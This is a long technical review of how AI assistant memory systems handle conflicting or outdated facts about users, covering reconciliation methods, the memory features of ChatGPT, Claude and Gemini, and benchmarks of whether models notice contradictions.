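| Error rate | Superseded value in context (missed merges) | Clean contexts (missed merges) | Current value no longer active (false merges) | Clean contexts (false merges) |
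|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 87.7% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 79.7% | 6.1% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 73.0% | 12.5% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 55.3% |

Both errors lower the share of clean contexts by about the same amount. After a missed merge, though, the model may still choose correctly, because the current value is still in the store and usually appears in the context beside the old one. A false merge removes a fact, and nothing in the context indicates that it is missing.

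In these tests, a visible conflict did less harm than one the software had settled wrongly. With both error rates at 5%, 18.3% of contexts contained a superseded value, but the small model Qwen2 7B repeated one in only 4.2% of its replies. In another test, messages arrived out of order, so a late message with an older timestamp could retire the newer one. Superseded values then appeared in 13.3% of contexts, and the model repeated one in 13.3% of its replies, because the current value was often absent.

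Murshed found the same weakness in overwriting. When the final updates to a quarter of the facts arrived before the statements they should have replaced, overwriting with perfect keys put the current value first for 73.4% of questions, down from 97.9%. None of the contexts contained a conflict, because the store had kept only one version of each fact. Sorting updates by stated date instead of order of arrival avoids the problem if the dates are right.

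#### Keys assigned by a language model

In the main test, a simple rule assigned the keys by looking for known names and attribute words. Deng and Sinchaisri also had a model reword the messages and compared the rule with four small open-weight models. The rule missed 245 of 1,268 messages but never assigned a wrong key. The models missed 5 to 25 but put 13 to 93 under the wrong attribute, usually by treating a change of room as a change of time.

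The rule still produced better contexts. With its keys, 78.1% were clean, compared with 56.0% to 64.4% for the models. Deng and Sinchaisri conclude that avoiding wrong keys matters more than catching every revision. This is plausible, but the misfiled messages can't account for the whole difference, so something else must also have removed facts. The best of the models misfiled 13 messages, yet the current value was no longer active for 27.5% of requests. A misfiled message can displace at most two current values, and each fact came up in at most two requests, so 13 messages could affect at most 52 of the 720 requests, or about 7%.

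A decision step modelled on Mem0's older design did worse with most of the models. In that design, a model compared each new fact with the five most similar ones. Between 29.2% and 59.6% of the step's contexts were clean.

#### Ordinary conversation has no list of attributes

The generated histories used only six attributes, all known in advance. To test models without such a list, Deng and Sinchaisri selected 32 LongMemEval questions for which a user had stated one value and later another. Models had to invent a key for each relevant message and were scored on merge recall, the share of statement pairs in which both statements received the same key.

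Qwen2 7B assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages and didn't give any of the 32 pairs a matching key. A model might, for example, file one message under "5K, personal best" and the next under "running, fastest time". Showing the model similar keys already in the store raised merge recall to 6.2%, or two pairs out of 32, and no other method did better. Showing it these keys also raised the share of keys that messages about unrelated questions had in common from 4.2% to 29.4%, which risks false merges.

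Keys barely improved the contexts, which contained a superseded value for 59.4% to 71.9% of the questions, compared with 71.9% when the software did not try to resolve updates. A plain keyword search with recency weighting returned clean contexts 25.0% of the time, as often as the best keyed method.

The sample is small, and the models had only seven billion parameters. A frontier model might well name attributes more consistently, and Deng and Sinchaisri don't rule out that a system trained for the task could do better. But their results show that replacement by key depends on consistent keys. If the writer gives two statements about the same attribute different keys, both stay active, leaving retrieval and the answering model to handle the conflict.

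### Searching beyond the attribute that changed

Even perfect keys wouldn't reveal the conflict between the cyclist's broken leg and her cycling, because the injury belongs under her health and the cycling under her commute. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM to find old memories that a change in another part of the user's life has made unreliable.

CUPMEM sorts memories into broad domains, such as health, and narrower slots within them. Its designers fixed this scheme in advance and didn't base it on STALE's list of attributes. When a new conversation arrives, a model extracts possible changes in the user's situation. The software then gathers old memories to check from three places:

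- the slots that the change directly concerns, such as her physical condition;
- other slots that the change could affect, such as her commute;
- a limited search of the whole store.

A model examines each of these memories and keeps it, marks it as stale, replaces it or marks its slot as unknown. The last option is useful after the injury, when the assistant has no information about how the user will get to work but can stop assuming that she'll cycle. When the user makes a request, CUPMEM bases its answer on active memories and treats stale ones only as history. It also rejects a request's premise if the premise relies on a retired memory.

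CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall on STALE, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone, but its results differed greatly across the three kinds of question. On direct questions, it was right 91% of the time for implied updates and 89% for propagated conflicts, so the wider search seems to have nearly closed the usual gap between the two. For questions with a false premise, the rates were 78% and 75%, up from zero.

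Natural requests remained much harder. CUPMEM handled 32% of them correctly for implied updates and 43% for propagated conflicts, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the history directly. All three kinds of question used the same store, but CUPMEM often failed to produce a suitable commute plan from the same memories that let it answer that the user no longer cycles to work. Retiring the old belief is apparently not enough if the answer doesn't use the new one.

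The benchmark's creators reported the 68.0% figure, which reflects the restrictions at reading time as well as the checks at writing. The result still suggests that a writer can find many conflicts across topics if it checks for consequences as well as similar text.

### What reconciliation can destroy

A false merge can delete a true fact, and overwriting makes the loss permanent. Qin and Lu add that overwriting reduces a genuine conflict to a single answer and discards the user's earlier situation. That situation can matter, since a user might ask which medicine she took last year or how long she was a vegetarian. Murshed warns against overwriting where the history is itself the record, as in audits or disputed claims about a person. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a paper on filtering memories, recommends making both keeping and deleting memories auditable and reversible where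 possible.

Keeping everything also has a drawback. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that retiring a fact from retrieval doesn't erase it, and their own system doesn't fully delete facts. If a user asks an assistant to forget her former partner's address, giving the address an end date isn't enough, because the address is still stored.

Preferences that hold under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, are especially easy to lose if they share a key such as (user, drink). The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against applying a newest-wins rule to every kind of conflict.

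Deng and Sinchaisri measured a similar loss with meetings. Each person in this test had a standup and a separate sync. When the key recorded only the person and that the event was a meeting, a new time for one meeting could replace the other's time, and only half of the requests retrieved the current value. When the key also included the meeting's name, every request retrieved the current value. But more detailed keys make it easier to miss a real revision. If a meeting is called "the standup" in one message and "the morning call" in the next, the two times get different keys and both stay active.

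Facts with several correct values at once cause the same problem. In the larger StaleBench store, which has many such facts, a memory that allowed only one value per fact preserved 89.0% of the values that were valid together, while a memory that stored everything and weighted entries by recency preserved 94.0%.

### Removing a conflict without reasoning about it

When Personal Fact Memory replaces a 9:30 standup with one at 10:45, no model reads the two times together. The store is consistent afterwards only because the latest statement always replaces the earlier one.

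ERASE, CUPMEM and Mem0's older design put old and new memories in one context and have a model judge them. But this happens in a separate call, and the model that later talks to the user may receive only the result. It can't explain why a memory disappeared, or ask the user about it, unless the store has kept a record.

Deleting a conflicting memory is usually fine when the user has a new address, but it doesn't resolve two incompatible promises. Removing the sofa delivery from memory doesn't cancel the delivery, so the assistant still has to contact the shop or ask the user to change her flights. These tests of write-time reconciliation cover facts about people, not the assistant's own promises, so they offer little evidence of how well reconciliation would handle conflicting promises.

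Some designs leave a conflict open on purpose. Memanto can save both values with a warning. Qin and Lu's proposed system can record a new value as an unresolved alternative, resolve the conflict when more evidence arrives, and restore the earlier value if the user retracts the new one. The assistant can later ask the user which value is right, provided that retrieval returns both.

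## How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini bring memories into a conversation

Most of the systems covered so far select memories for each request. An assistant can also use a standing summary, a text about the user that the software adds to every new conversation. If the summary contains two conflicting memories, both enter the context even when no request resembles both. The process that writes the summary also reads many old conversations, so it may encounter a conflict before the user asks anything.

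OpenAI and Anthropic describe their assistants' memory in much less detail than researchers describe their own memory systems. The companies explain fairly clearly how ChatGPT and Claude save memories, but less clearly which memories the model reads.

### ChatGPT's list of saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or let it pick up details itself, and they could view and delete what it saved, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In practice, ChatGPT relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", as OpenAI acknowledged two years later in *Dreaming*. ChatGPT saved these memories only during conversations, and they tended to become outdated.

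They could also contradict one another. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an explanation that OpenAI published in June 2026, which gives the example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle." These can both be true, since a runner can sprain an ankle without giving up the race, but the injury casts doubt on whether she will train in the next few weeks. This is therefore a propagated conflict, like the cyclist's broken leg. The old system relied on users to update memories by hand, so both notes could stay on the list indefinitely.

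OpenAI added that such contradictions made personalisation less accurate, so conflicting memories did affect replies. The explanation doesn't cover how often this happened or whether the model had both notes in its context at the time.

### Dreaming

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations as well as the saved list. It used the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that reads many conversations and synthesises a "memory state" from them. Paying users got a version that referred to all their past conversations, and two months later free users got a lighter version that referred only to recent ones.

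For about a year, ChatGPT had two memories with different rules. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change. Suppose a user saved "I'm vegetarian" in 2024 and mentioned a chicken recipe she loved in 2025. Dreaming could pick up the chicken recipe while the saved note stayed unchanged. Even if dreaming handled every conflict among past chats perfectly, its results could still conflict with the saved memories.

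In June 2026, OpenAI launched Dreaming V3, a version that works without the saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can switch back to the old list.

The new version can revise a memory without new information from the user. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Write-time reconciliation can't do this. The trip is an easy case, though, because the memory includes the date when it becomes outdated, unlike a memory of a gym habit that has since lapsed.

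### What OpenAI's evaluations measured

OpenAI compared saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025), and Dreaming V3 (2026). The table gives the percentage scores reported by The Decoder and by Windows Report in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

| Test | What a correct reply has to do | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
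| Factual recall | Use a fact about the user, such as which camera she owns | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Preferences | Follow a preference, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Accuracy over time | Take account of time that has passed, such as a trip that has ended | Not given | 52.2 | 75.1 |

Accuracy over time is the closest of the three to a test of conflicting memories. Its error rate fell from 47.8% to 24.9%. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for takeaway that is still available tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. With the new memory, it recommends places near her home in California, where it is still Saturday.

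The scores are good evidence that ChatGPT now gives fewer outdated answers, but they don't measure how often it reconciles conflicting memories. ChatGPT would give the same correct reply whether dreaming had marked the trip as over or dropped it altogether. Some of the improvement may also come from no longer using the saved list, which was a source of stale memories in the 2025 setup.

### What ChatGPT reads in a new conversation

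According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the user's history for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response.

Users can read and correct a memory summary, but it is only a high-level view and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model reads the whole summary in every conversation, reads a fuller version that the user can't see, or receives only the parts that seem relevant. This matters for the conjecture because selecting by relevance can't separate two memories if the software always loads everything that dreaming has written. If it loads only selected parts, the memories of the marathon and the ankle might still end up in different conversations.

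Outsiders have only limited knowledge of how this works. In 2025, Willison complained about what he called ChatGPT's "memory dossier" because he wanted to know as much as possible about what was going into his context. His complaint concerned an earlier version, so it can't establish how Dreaming V3 works.

More recently, in the OpenAI user forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, chiemi_baba reported that ChatGPT could sometimes retrieve memories from February 2026 but could no longer retrieve those from July 2025. Another user replied that OpenAI's FAQ lists recency and how often someone talks about a topic among the factors that keep a memory "top of mind", but doesn't give the exact calculation. One person's missing memories could easily have another cause, such as a bug. If frequency does count, though, ChatGPT could retrieve often-repeated memories instead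 of one that contradicts them, as in a store-all memory.

ChatGPT's many sources also make it hard to remove one of two conflicting pieces of information. OpenAI advises users to delete unwanted information from the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. A user who corrects her address in the summary may still have the old one in an archived chat and in a delivery receipt in Gmail. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI doesn't explain whether dreaming could pick up the old address again from one of these sources.

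Users cannot easily count how often conflicting memories appear together. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, but the list can leave out factors that shaped the answer.

### Claude's move from a daily summary to separate topics

Claude's software used to summarise the user's chats outside projects, update the summary every 24 hours and supply it as context for every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still describes this design because a few organisations continue to use it.

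Anthropic replaced Claude's daily synthesised summary with individual entries sorted by category for most users on July 10, 2026, according to its release notes. Claude reads and updates these entries during conversations. Within about five weeks of that change, OpenAI made the opposite one, moving from a list to a synthesised summary.

The new design removes the wait of up to a day, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can save this during the chat and use it in the next one. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude reads all the topics at the start of a conversation or only those that seem relevant. If it reads them all, two conflicting topics will always be in the context together. If it reads only some, a request for a training plan might lead it to open the topic about running but not the one about injuries.

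By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects, which include health. If a user tells Claude that she is training for a marathon and later that she has sprained her ankle, Claude might save only that she is training. In later conversations, it would look as if retrieval had kept two conflicting memories apart, even though Claude had stored only one. Turning on storage of sensitive topics later doesn't recover what she said before.

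Searching past chats is a separate feature, available only on paid plans. Users can ask Claude to find an earlier discussion, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, with links to the chats that Claude used. Willison welcomed this because it lets users see when and how Claude accesses earlier conversations. A user could check whether a search had returned both of her addresses. But Anthropic doesn't say how many results a search returns or how it ranks them, so the benchmarks' co-retrieval rates may not apply to Claude.

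When a user deletes a conversation, Claude keeps the memory entries that came from it, so a wrong entry may have no original conversation left to check it against. A chat can also outlast its memory entries in organisations that limit how long they keep data, because the software may delete an entry that nobody has updated within the set period. This removes outdated facts such as old addresses, but it can also remove correct ones such as a birthplace.

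### How projects divide Claude's memory

In August 2026, Anthropic still described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside any project. By November it had changed this. The table shows which memories Claude can now use by default for someone with two projects.

| Where the user is chatting | General memory | Memory of project A | Memory of project B |
|---|---|---|---|
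| Outside any project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In project A | Yes | Yes | No |
| In project B | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose one project contains a plan to spend August in Leeds and another contains a promise to run a workshop in Bristol that month. Neither project's conversations can use the other's memory, so Claude can notice the conflict only in a chat outside both projects, and only if it reads both entries. The user can also turn off "Use account memory" for a project, which keeps that project's memory fully separate.

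Claude's search of past chats remains more strictly divided by project than its memory. In a project, Claude can search only that project's chats, and outside projects it can search only chats that don't belong to one. Claude might therefore have a memory that the user is going to Leeds but be unable to look up the chat in which she planned it.

ChatGPT's project-only memory blocks access in both directions between a project and the user's other chats. A locked chat, also offered by OpenAI, blocks it in only one. The locked chat can use her regular memories, but what she writes while it is locked doesn't affect her other conversations. If she mentions a new address only there, ChatGPT can use both the old and new addresses in the locked chat, but only the old one elsewhere.

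### Gemini

In November 2024, Google began letting some Gemini subscribers save information about themselves. Gemini became able to refer to past chats in February 2025, and in August 2025 Google added a setting that lets it learn from them without being asked. Gemini therefore uses both saved statements and old conversations, and the two can disagree, as in ChatGPT. These features don't show whether Gemini loads a standing summary, how often Google rebuilds any such summary, how Gemini searches old chats or how it separates projects. Google's Memory Bank is a service for developers, so its limit on retrieved memories may not apply to the Gemini app.

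### What a standing summary does to the conjecture

A standing summary could help with the sofa delivery and the Lisbon flights. If it were updated daily, like Claude's old one, it could include both by Wednesday, the day after the user asked for the flights. If she then asked what to pack for Lisbon, the model would also read about the sofa, even though her question isn't about furniture, and she would still have a day to change the delivery.

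Conflicting memories in a standing summary always enter a conversation together. The conjecture that relevance-based retrieval keeps conflicting memories apart is therefore wrong about conflicts that survive in such a summary, including those between distant topics, where the conjecture otherwise looks strongest.

But a summary has to leave things out, and it might omit a detail like a sofa delivery. Claude's old summary concentrated on work. Suppose, for illustration, that a summary keeps each detail with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. It then has a 9% chance of keeping both members of a conflicting pair, a 42% chance of keeping exactly one and a 49% chance of keeping neither. So when it keeps any of the pair, it usually keeps only one. Summarising could thus separate conflicting memories more thoroughly than retrieval does, because the assistant can't recover an omitted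 detail in later requests unless it also searches the old chats.

The process that writes the summary might detect the conflict first, but only if it reads both statements together. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many conversations dreaming reads at a time. If a process divided 500 conversations at random into batches of 50, two particular conversations would share a batch only 9.8% of the time (49/499). It would detect many more conflicts if it also read its previous summary with each batch, because it could then compare new statements with any earlier facts the summary had kept.

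### Reconciling, dropping or keeping both sides

A background process that finds two conflicting statements can reconcile them, drop one without comment or keep both. In their accounts, the companies give some examples but don't say how often each outcome occurs.

ChatGPT kept both the marathon and the sprained ankle in its saved list, but no background process was revising that list. OpenAI presents dreaming as an improvement, and the higher score for accuracy over time suggests that it is. The new profiles could still contain contradictions.

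ChatGPT could drop one of two conflicting memories, since details from past chats can disappear as it updates what it treats as useful, but OpenAI gives no example of this. A prose profile could also keep a topic but lose the details that made two memories conflict, as the systems that Yang and colleagues tested often did. For example, if a user asks for metric units in recipes and inches in woodworking plans, a profile that says only "prefers metric" removes the apparent conflict but loses her preference for inches. Some users care about exact wording for this reason. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user described using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and called the change to a summary really disruptive.

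The clearest example of reconciliation comes from agents rather than consumer assistants. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming", for a process that organises an agent's memory and corrects mistakes. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), the process runs while the agent is idle and rereads the logs of earlier sessions. In one test, Claude was playing the video game *Pokémon Red* and kept falling into the same trap because it had noted a building's position incorrectly. The dreaming process checked the note against the original log and corrected the note, and Claude then got through that part of the game.

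This shows that a background process can correct a memory by comparing it with the evidence it came from. But it is a single, favourable case, because a building in a game has a fixed position and the log recorded what happened there. If a user gives different birthplaces in two conversations, a log of those conversations doesn't show which one is right.

The same process also selects valuable memories to load at the start of new sessions. 杨 reports that this selection has to stay small, because too much text uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions, so it matters how much an agent stores. Over 10,000 steps of the game, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 accumulated 413 memory files, many of them soon outdated, and spent much of its effort searching them. Claude Fable 5 kept only nine. An agent can probably read all nine files, which would put any conflict between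 them in its context. With 413 files it has to search, and the search may return only one side of a conflict.

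## Whether a model notices a conflict placed in front of it

Suppose retrieval has put two conflicting home addresses for a user in the context. The assistant might ask which is current, or it might use one without comment, in which case the reply looks the same whether or not the model compared them. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of noticing. Some ask the assistant whether the history contains a contradiction, while others check whether a reply mentions one unprompted or whether an outdated memory changes the answer. Models seem to notice almost none of the conflicts in some tests and most of them in others.

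### Asking directly about a contradiction

Tao and colleagues built *MemConflict* around 12 simulated users. Each has about 52 conversations with an assistant over four years, totalling about 204,000 tokens. The conversations contain the three kinds of conflict introduced earlier: circumstances that change, stable facts that a false statement contradicts 10 to 45 conversations later, and preferences that depend on the situation. They also contain similar facts about friends and relatives, which a memory system could confuse with facts about the user.

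The researchers asked roughly 124 questions per user, each right after the conversation that completed a conflict. The correct answer is the newest value for a changed circumstance and the original value for a stable fact. For a preference, the question names one option, such as coffee, and asks when the user prefers it.

Further questions tested whether a system noticed conflicts. For stable facts, some asked directly whether the history contained incompatible statements. For changed circumstances, a system had to recognise the change and put the old and new values in the right order. The table shows the percentage scores of six memory systems, all using GPT-5 mini wherever they needed a language model.

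| System | Changed fact: correct | Changed fact: change recognised | Stable fact: correct | Stable fact: contradiction recognised | Stable fact: correct memory in top three | Preference: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36 | 29 | 26 | 25 | 36 | 71 |
| LangMem | 50 | 36 | 19 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| Letta | 40 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 42 | 84 |
| MemOS | 38 | 38 | 44 | 24 | 57 | 84 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 11 | 19 | 15 | 29 | 77 |
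| Memobase | 41 | 35 | 42 | 7 | 53 | 24 |

No system recognised more than about a quarter of the contradictions, even when the question pointed to them. Memobase answered 42% of the questions about stable facts correctly but recognised only 7% of the contradictions. An assistant can apparently give the right birthplace without noticing that the user also gave a wrong one. Memobase keeps a structured profile of each user. If the profile had room for only one birthplace, that would produce this pattern, because Memobase would not keep both answers there to compare.

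The recognition scores measure the whole system, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed a conflict in its context. The system may have failed to store or retrieve one of the two statements. The retrieval scores can't rule this out, because they track only the correct memory. A context with both birthplaces counts the same as one with only the correct birthplace, so *MemConflict* doesn't measure whether conflicting memories are retrieved together.

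The retrieval scores still allow a rough estimate of how often the model recognises a contradiction when it receives both statements. A-Mem had the correct memory among its top three for 36% of questions about stable facts. If that rate also held for the recognition questions, and the model answered from those three memories, it received both statements in at most 36% of cases. It recognised the contradiction in 25% of cases, which would be at least 69% of the cases where it received both statements. A-Mem's low score is therefore compatible with a model that recognises most of the contradictions it receives. For Memobase, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 13%.

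One of the researchers, Zhiyu Li, works for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the system with the highest average accuracy in the test. This is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it doesn't explain the low recognition scores, since MemOS itself recognised only 24% of the contradictions.

### Adding one outdated fact to the context

Poikarayil and colleagues chose the contents of the context themselves, so storage and retrieval couldn't affect the result. They used 74 questions from one task in MemoryAgentBench, a public test of agent memory. The task consists of numbered statements, some of which replace earlier ones. For each question, a model received four statements. In one version, these were the latest statement about the fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement took the place of one unrelated statement. The prompt said that higher-numbered statements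 were newer and replaced lower ones.

Without the outdated statement, both models answered every question correctly. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the old value. The outdated memories in StaleBench caused a similar drop.

However, the prompt also required the shortest possible answer with no explanation, so the models had no opportunity to mention a conflict. The test shows which value they chose, but not whether they noticed there were two. A model that gave the old value may have overlooked the newer statement, or it may have compared the two and failed to apply the rule.

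The old values also had an unfair advantage, because many of them matched what the models had learned in training. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd instead. World knowledge alone didn't cause the errors, because both models accepted Kyd when the statement about Beaumarchais was absent. But it may have made the old statement harder to discard. A user's new address doesn't contradict anything in a model's training, so the effect on personal memories could well be smaller. Repeating the test with unfamiliar names, or with the true statement last, would help settle this.

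Surrounding text made the problem worse. In the retrieval runs by Poikarayil and colleagues described earlier, both versions of a fact were always in the context. As the number of statements grew, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on conflict questions fell from 25.7% to 12.2%, while its accuracy on other questions fell from 100% to 88.5%. With a history five times as long, accuracy on conflict questions fell from 55.6% to 34.9%.

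These results come from two models in the same family, and the researchers had already used the 74 questions to develop their prompt. The comparison between the two versions of the context is still fair because both used the same prompt.

### Whether the reply mentions the contradiction

A stricter test is whether an assistant points out a contradiction when the user asks an ordinary question. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) includes such questions in BEAM, a benchmark of 100 computer-generated conversations of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation has 20 questions. Two test how the assistant handles contradictions, and the rest test nine other memory abilities, with two questions each.

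In one example, a user researching property investment asks, "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" The user has said they never attended any, but has also mentioned a webinar about rental housing in Turkey. The ideal answer points out both statements and asks which is correct. Human annotators broke each ideal answer into separate points, and a language model gave no, half or full credit for each point.

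The table shows the percentage scores of four models that received a whole conversation of about 100,000 tokens, so both statements were in the context.

| Model | Contradictions | Recalling a detail | Updated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.1 | 42.5 | 43.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 | 51.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2 | 27.3 | 27.5 |

The models could often find a detail in the conversation, but they almost never reported a contradiction. Retrieval of only the five most similar exchanges, instead of the whole conversation, made little difference, with contradiction scores between 1.8% and 5.0%. No contradiction score exceeded 5.3% at any conversation length or with any method, including a memory system designed by Tavakoli and colleagues.

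These scores probably understate how often the models noticed both statements, because the benchmark measures whether a model reports a contradiction and asks about it, which requires more than noticing it. If the user first said that they had never attended a webinar and later mentioned attending one, the first statement may be out of date. A model could reasonably answer yes and describe the webinar, but a checklist based on the ideal answer would give it little credit.

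In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested their own memory system on 70 of BEAM's contradiction questions. It passed 29, and Mem0 passed 5. Their system sorts facts into categories such as health, preferences and obligations, and it keeps both values when it is unclear whether a new one replaces the old. A version without the categories passed 19. They graded each answer as a pass or a fail, so these figures aren't comparable with the percentages in the table. The figures also reflect the whole system, including retrieval, and Mem0 may have failed mainly because it didn't return both statements.

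### Describing a conflict without asking about it

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models are much better at noticing conflicts than BEAM's low scores might imply. Their benchmark, TANGLE, contains the 541 conflicts described earlier, which have no single answer. In 193 of these, the right choice depends on a circumstance that the user hasn't mentioned, such as who will read a message. In 121, the user keeps starting and abandoning a habit, and in 227, sources disagree.

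To test reading without retrieval, the researchers gave five models all the memories needed to see the conflict, along with six others on related subjects. They shuffled the memories and gave no hint that any of them conflicted. The user then asked for something ordinary, such as help with an exercise routine. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 separately graded each reply from 0 to 4 on several qualities. The table gives averages for a subset of 60 conflicts.

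| Quality of the reply | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the conflict | 3.27 | 3.02 |
| Explains it from the memories | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| Expresses suitable uncertainty | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Asks for the missing information | 1.54 | 1.69 |

When sources disagree, a reply scores 3 for identifying the conflict if it describes the main disagreement and states at least one side's claim. It scores 2 if it mentions a discrepancy without giving the claims. An average of about 3 therefore means the models usually noticed the conflict, but it isn't a detection rate, because three quarters of the replies could have scored 4 and the rest 0.

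The models were much worse at asking the user about the conflict, which was the weakest quality for all five. STALE found a related gap between recognising that a fact had changed and accounting for the change in a later task.

The gap was widest for habits the user kept abandoning. Replies about these habits scored about 3.5 for faithfulness to the memories, but no more than about 1 for uncertainty and 0.7 for asking. The models recounted the user's history accurately and then recommended a plan as if this attempt would last.

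In one case, a user called Riley asked GPT-4o for help fitting piano practice around work and classes. The memories showed that Riley had repeatedly abandoned and resumed the same 30-minute routine. GPT-4o identified a rigid routine as a possible problem and suggested shorter sessions, but it didn't ask why the earlier attempts had failed. When the researchers added six related memories, it also recommended pop arrangements and printed fingering guides. The advice became more personal, but it still didn't explain the failures.

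Judging such replies takes some interpretation. Two human annotators who graded a sample gave the same score 59.1% of the time and scores within one point of each other 85.8% of the time.

### What makes a conflict easier to notice

The amount of text probably explains much of the difference between BEAM and TANGLE. A TANGLE context contains about 15 short memories, or roughly 400 words, and most of them are relevant to the conflict. In BEAM, the model has to connect two remarks in a conversation of at least 100,000 tokens. But a few extra memories don't seem to matter much. In TANGLE, adding the six related memories lowered the average score for identifying the conflict only from 3.36 to 3.27 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and from 3.17 to 3.02 with Claude Opus 4.7.

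The kind of request also matters, because a request for help with a routine gives the assistant more room to discuss the user's history than a request for an address, which calls for a single answer. The obsolete-facts experiment also prohibited any explanation.

Yang and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for opposing words in the memories, and it found only 18.1% of TANGLE's conflicts. The models must therefore have connected the memories by their meaning, which is encouraging for conflicts that need some inference.

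An assistant with retrieval works under conditions somewhere between those of the two benchmarks. It usually reads only a few memories, as in TANGLE, but many requests are simple questions or tasks that don't call for a discussion of the past. Two tests described earlier gave intermediate results. In SubtleMemory, GPT-5.4 handled 68.7% of contradictory cases correctly when it received the original conversations. In the due-diligence test, the single agent flagged at most about a third of the conflicts for which it had read both figures.

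These rates greatly affect how often an assistant notices a direct conflict between stored memories. Suppose a request about two conflicting memories in the store retrieves both 97% of the time, as cosine search did in StaleBench. If the model notices 3% of the conflicts it retrieves, it would notice about 3% overall, and if it notices 68.7%, it would notice about 67% overall. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from unrelated tests. But at the lower rate, the assistant would miss almost every conflict even though retrieval usually returned both memories.

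How the software presents a memory can also determine whether the model uses it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, using rules a user had mentioned once in passing. For example, a programming team had banned a function after an incident, and the user later requested something for which that function was the obvious solution. This resembles a conflict with an earlier commitment, except that only one side is a memory. In all 20 scenarios the researchers checked, their memory system retrieved the rule, but the model often failed to apply it. A rival system, LangMem, did better, and displaying the retrieved rule more prominently closed most of the gap.

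Most of the poor results come from small or older models. The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were both in TANGLE, where Sonnet 5 scored most evenly across the qualities measured. In the obsolete-facts experiment, the newer and larger Qwen model was misled much less often. Liu and colleagues' system averaged 37.0% on BEAM with GPT-4.1 nano and 49.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, but an average over ten abilities doesn't show how much the contradiction score improved. Current frontier models probably notice more conflicts than BEAM's original scores suggest. It is less certain whether they also ask the user about them, since even Sonnet 5's lowest score was for asking.

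## Whether divided memory spares an agent the costs of inconsistency

An assistant whose conflicting memories never appear in the same context can still behave sensibly in each conversation. People with conflicting beliefs often do the same. Some philosophers explain this by fragmented belief, the view that one agent can hold several separate bodies of belief, each active in different situations. If they are right, keeping contradictions apart may be a reasonable way to run a large memory. But an inconsistency can harm an agent even if the agent never encounters it.

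### A street, a railway and an atlas

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gives an example of three inconsistent beliefs he once held about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

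Lewis denies that he ever believed all three at once. He says his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments that were active on different occasions. One included his belief about the street's direction, the other included his belief about the railway's direction, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. He avoided trouble because he never reasoned from a mixture of the fragments. When he finally put them together, he changed his mind about both directions and decided that the street and the railway run northeast–southwest. Deleting one of the three beliefs, as a memory system might, would have left him wrong about at least one of the directions.

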